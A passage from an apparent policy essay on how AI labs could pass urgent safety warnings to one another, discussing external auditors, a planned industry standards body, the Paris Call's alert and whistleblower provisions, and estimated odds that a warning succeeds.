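More go-betweens may soon be available. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. An auditor can compare labs only if it has more than one as a client. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each picked one of the same five firms at random, the chance that at least two of them shared an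 auditor would be 52%. That auditor would presumably sign a separate NDA with each client, so the labs should agree on the warning term before they hire anyone.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They modelled the plan on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had not yet explained how it would enforce those standards.

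None of these functions gives an individual researcher a route to another lab, since incident reports would come from the companies. The labs could add a tip service for individuals, like FINRA's, which would let the Friday researcher reach someone outside lab A. But the labs dropped their original plan for federal oversight after a draft executive order stalled, so tips would go to a private body and would probably not count as reports to the government under US whistleblower laws. The contract clause would therefore have to name the authority as a permitted recipient.

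The authority might be more useful keeping the list of duty contacts. It could test the phone numbers and make the clause a condition of membership, which would address the worry about adopting it alone.

Researchers may also trust the authority more if they know the people there. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano were among the possible scientific advisers, according to 李's article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. The article also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public concern. The labs could meet that criticism by having the authority's phone line working on its first day.

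The organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. The authority could still warn them, since a fault in a common training method could affect them too. Adding their duty contacts to the list would take almost no effort.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls rapid alert systems "essential". It also supports timely sharing of information, including between AI companies, about serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm". The Friday finding would fit that description well.

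However, the signers agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They named no contacts and set no date, so nobody at lab A could use the promise to send a warning that night. The French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). That criticism is fair, although a company that signed the call would look foolish if it punished an employee for sending such a warning.

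The Paris Call offers individuals somewhat more, because the governments that signed it promised whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. Britain signed, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London could benefit even though Google didn't sign. The United States did not sign, so most staff in San Francisco are not covered. In either country, an official would still have to pass the warning to the other lab. The companies also recognised the importance of "reporting lines that protect internal researchers", but these would take a concern to the researcher's own managers.

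### What friends would still do

Duty contacts would replace friends for the most basic job, finding someone at lab B who can act, and would do it better because a friend may be asleep, on holiday or working on something unrelated. Evaluators and auditors could replace friends in judging whether lab B is likely to have the same fault, if their contracts let them compare labs.

The contract clause would make personal ties more useful. As drafted, it limits the technical details to listed recipients, but it could also let the researcher tell a friend that a warning is waiting. The friend could then make sure that lab B's duty contact had read it and explain that the sender doesn't panic easily. They might also notice on Saturday afternoon that nobody had started the test. A list of approved dangers would also help, because two friends would know before a call what they could safely discuss.

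The test in the short message reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. Someone at lab B is more likely to spend a Friday night running 50 trials if a colleague vouches for the sender.

In the earlier illustration, a warning had about a 26% chance of passing all six steps. Suppose the remedies raised the chance of success from 80% to 95% at four steps: knowing whom to tell, being free to tell them, being believed and reaching someone with power. The warning's overall chance would rise to about 52%. If lab A also sent the warning to every lab on the list, it would not have to guess which ones shared the fault, and the overall chance would rise to about 65%. Most of the remaining risk is that nobody at lab A notices the fault.
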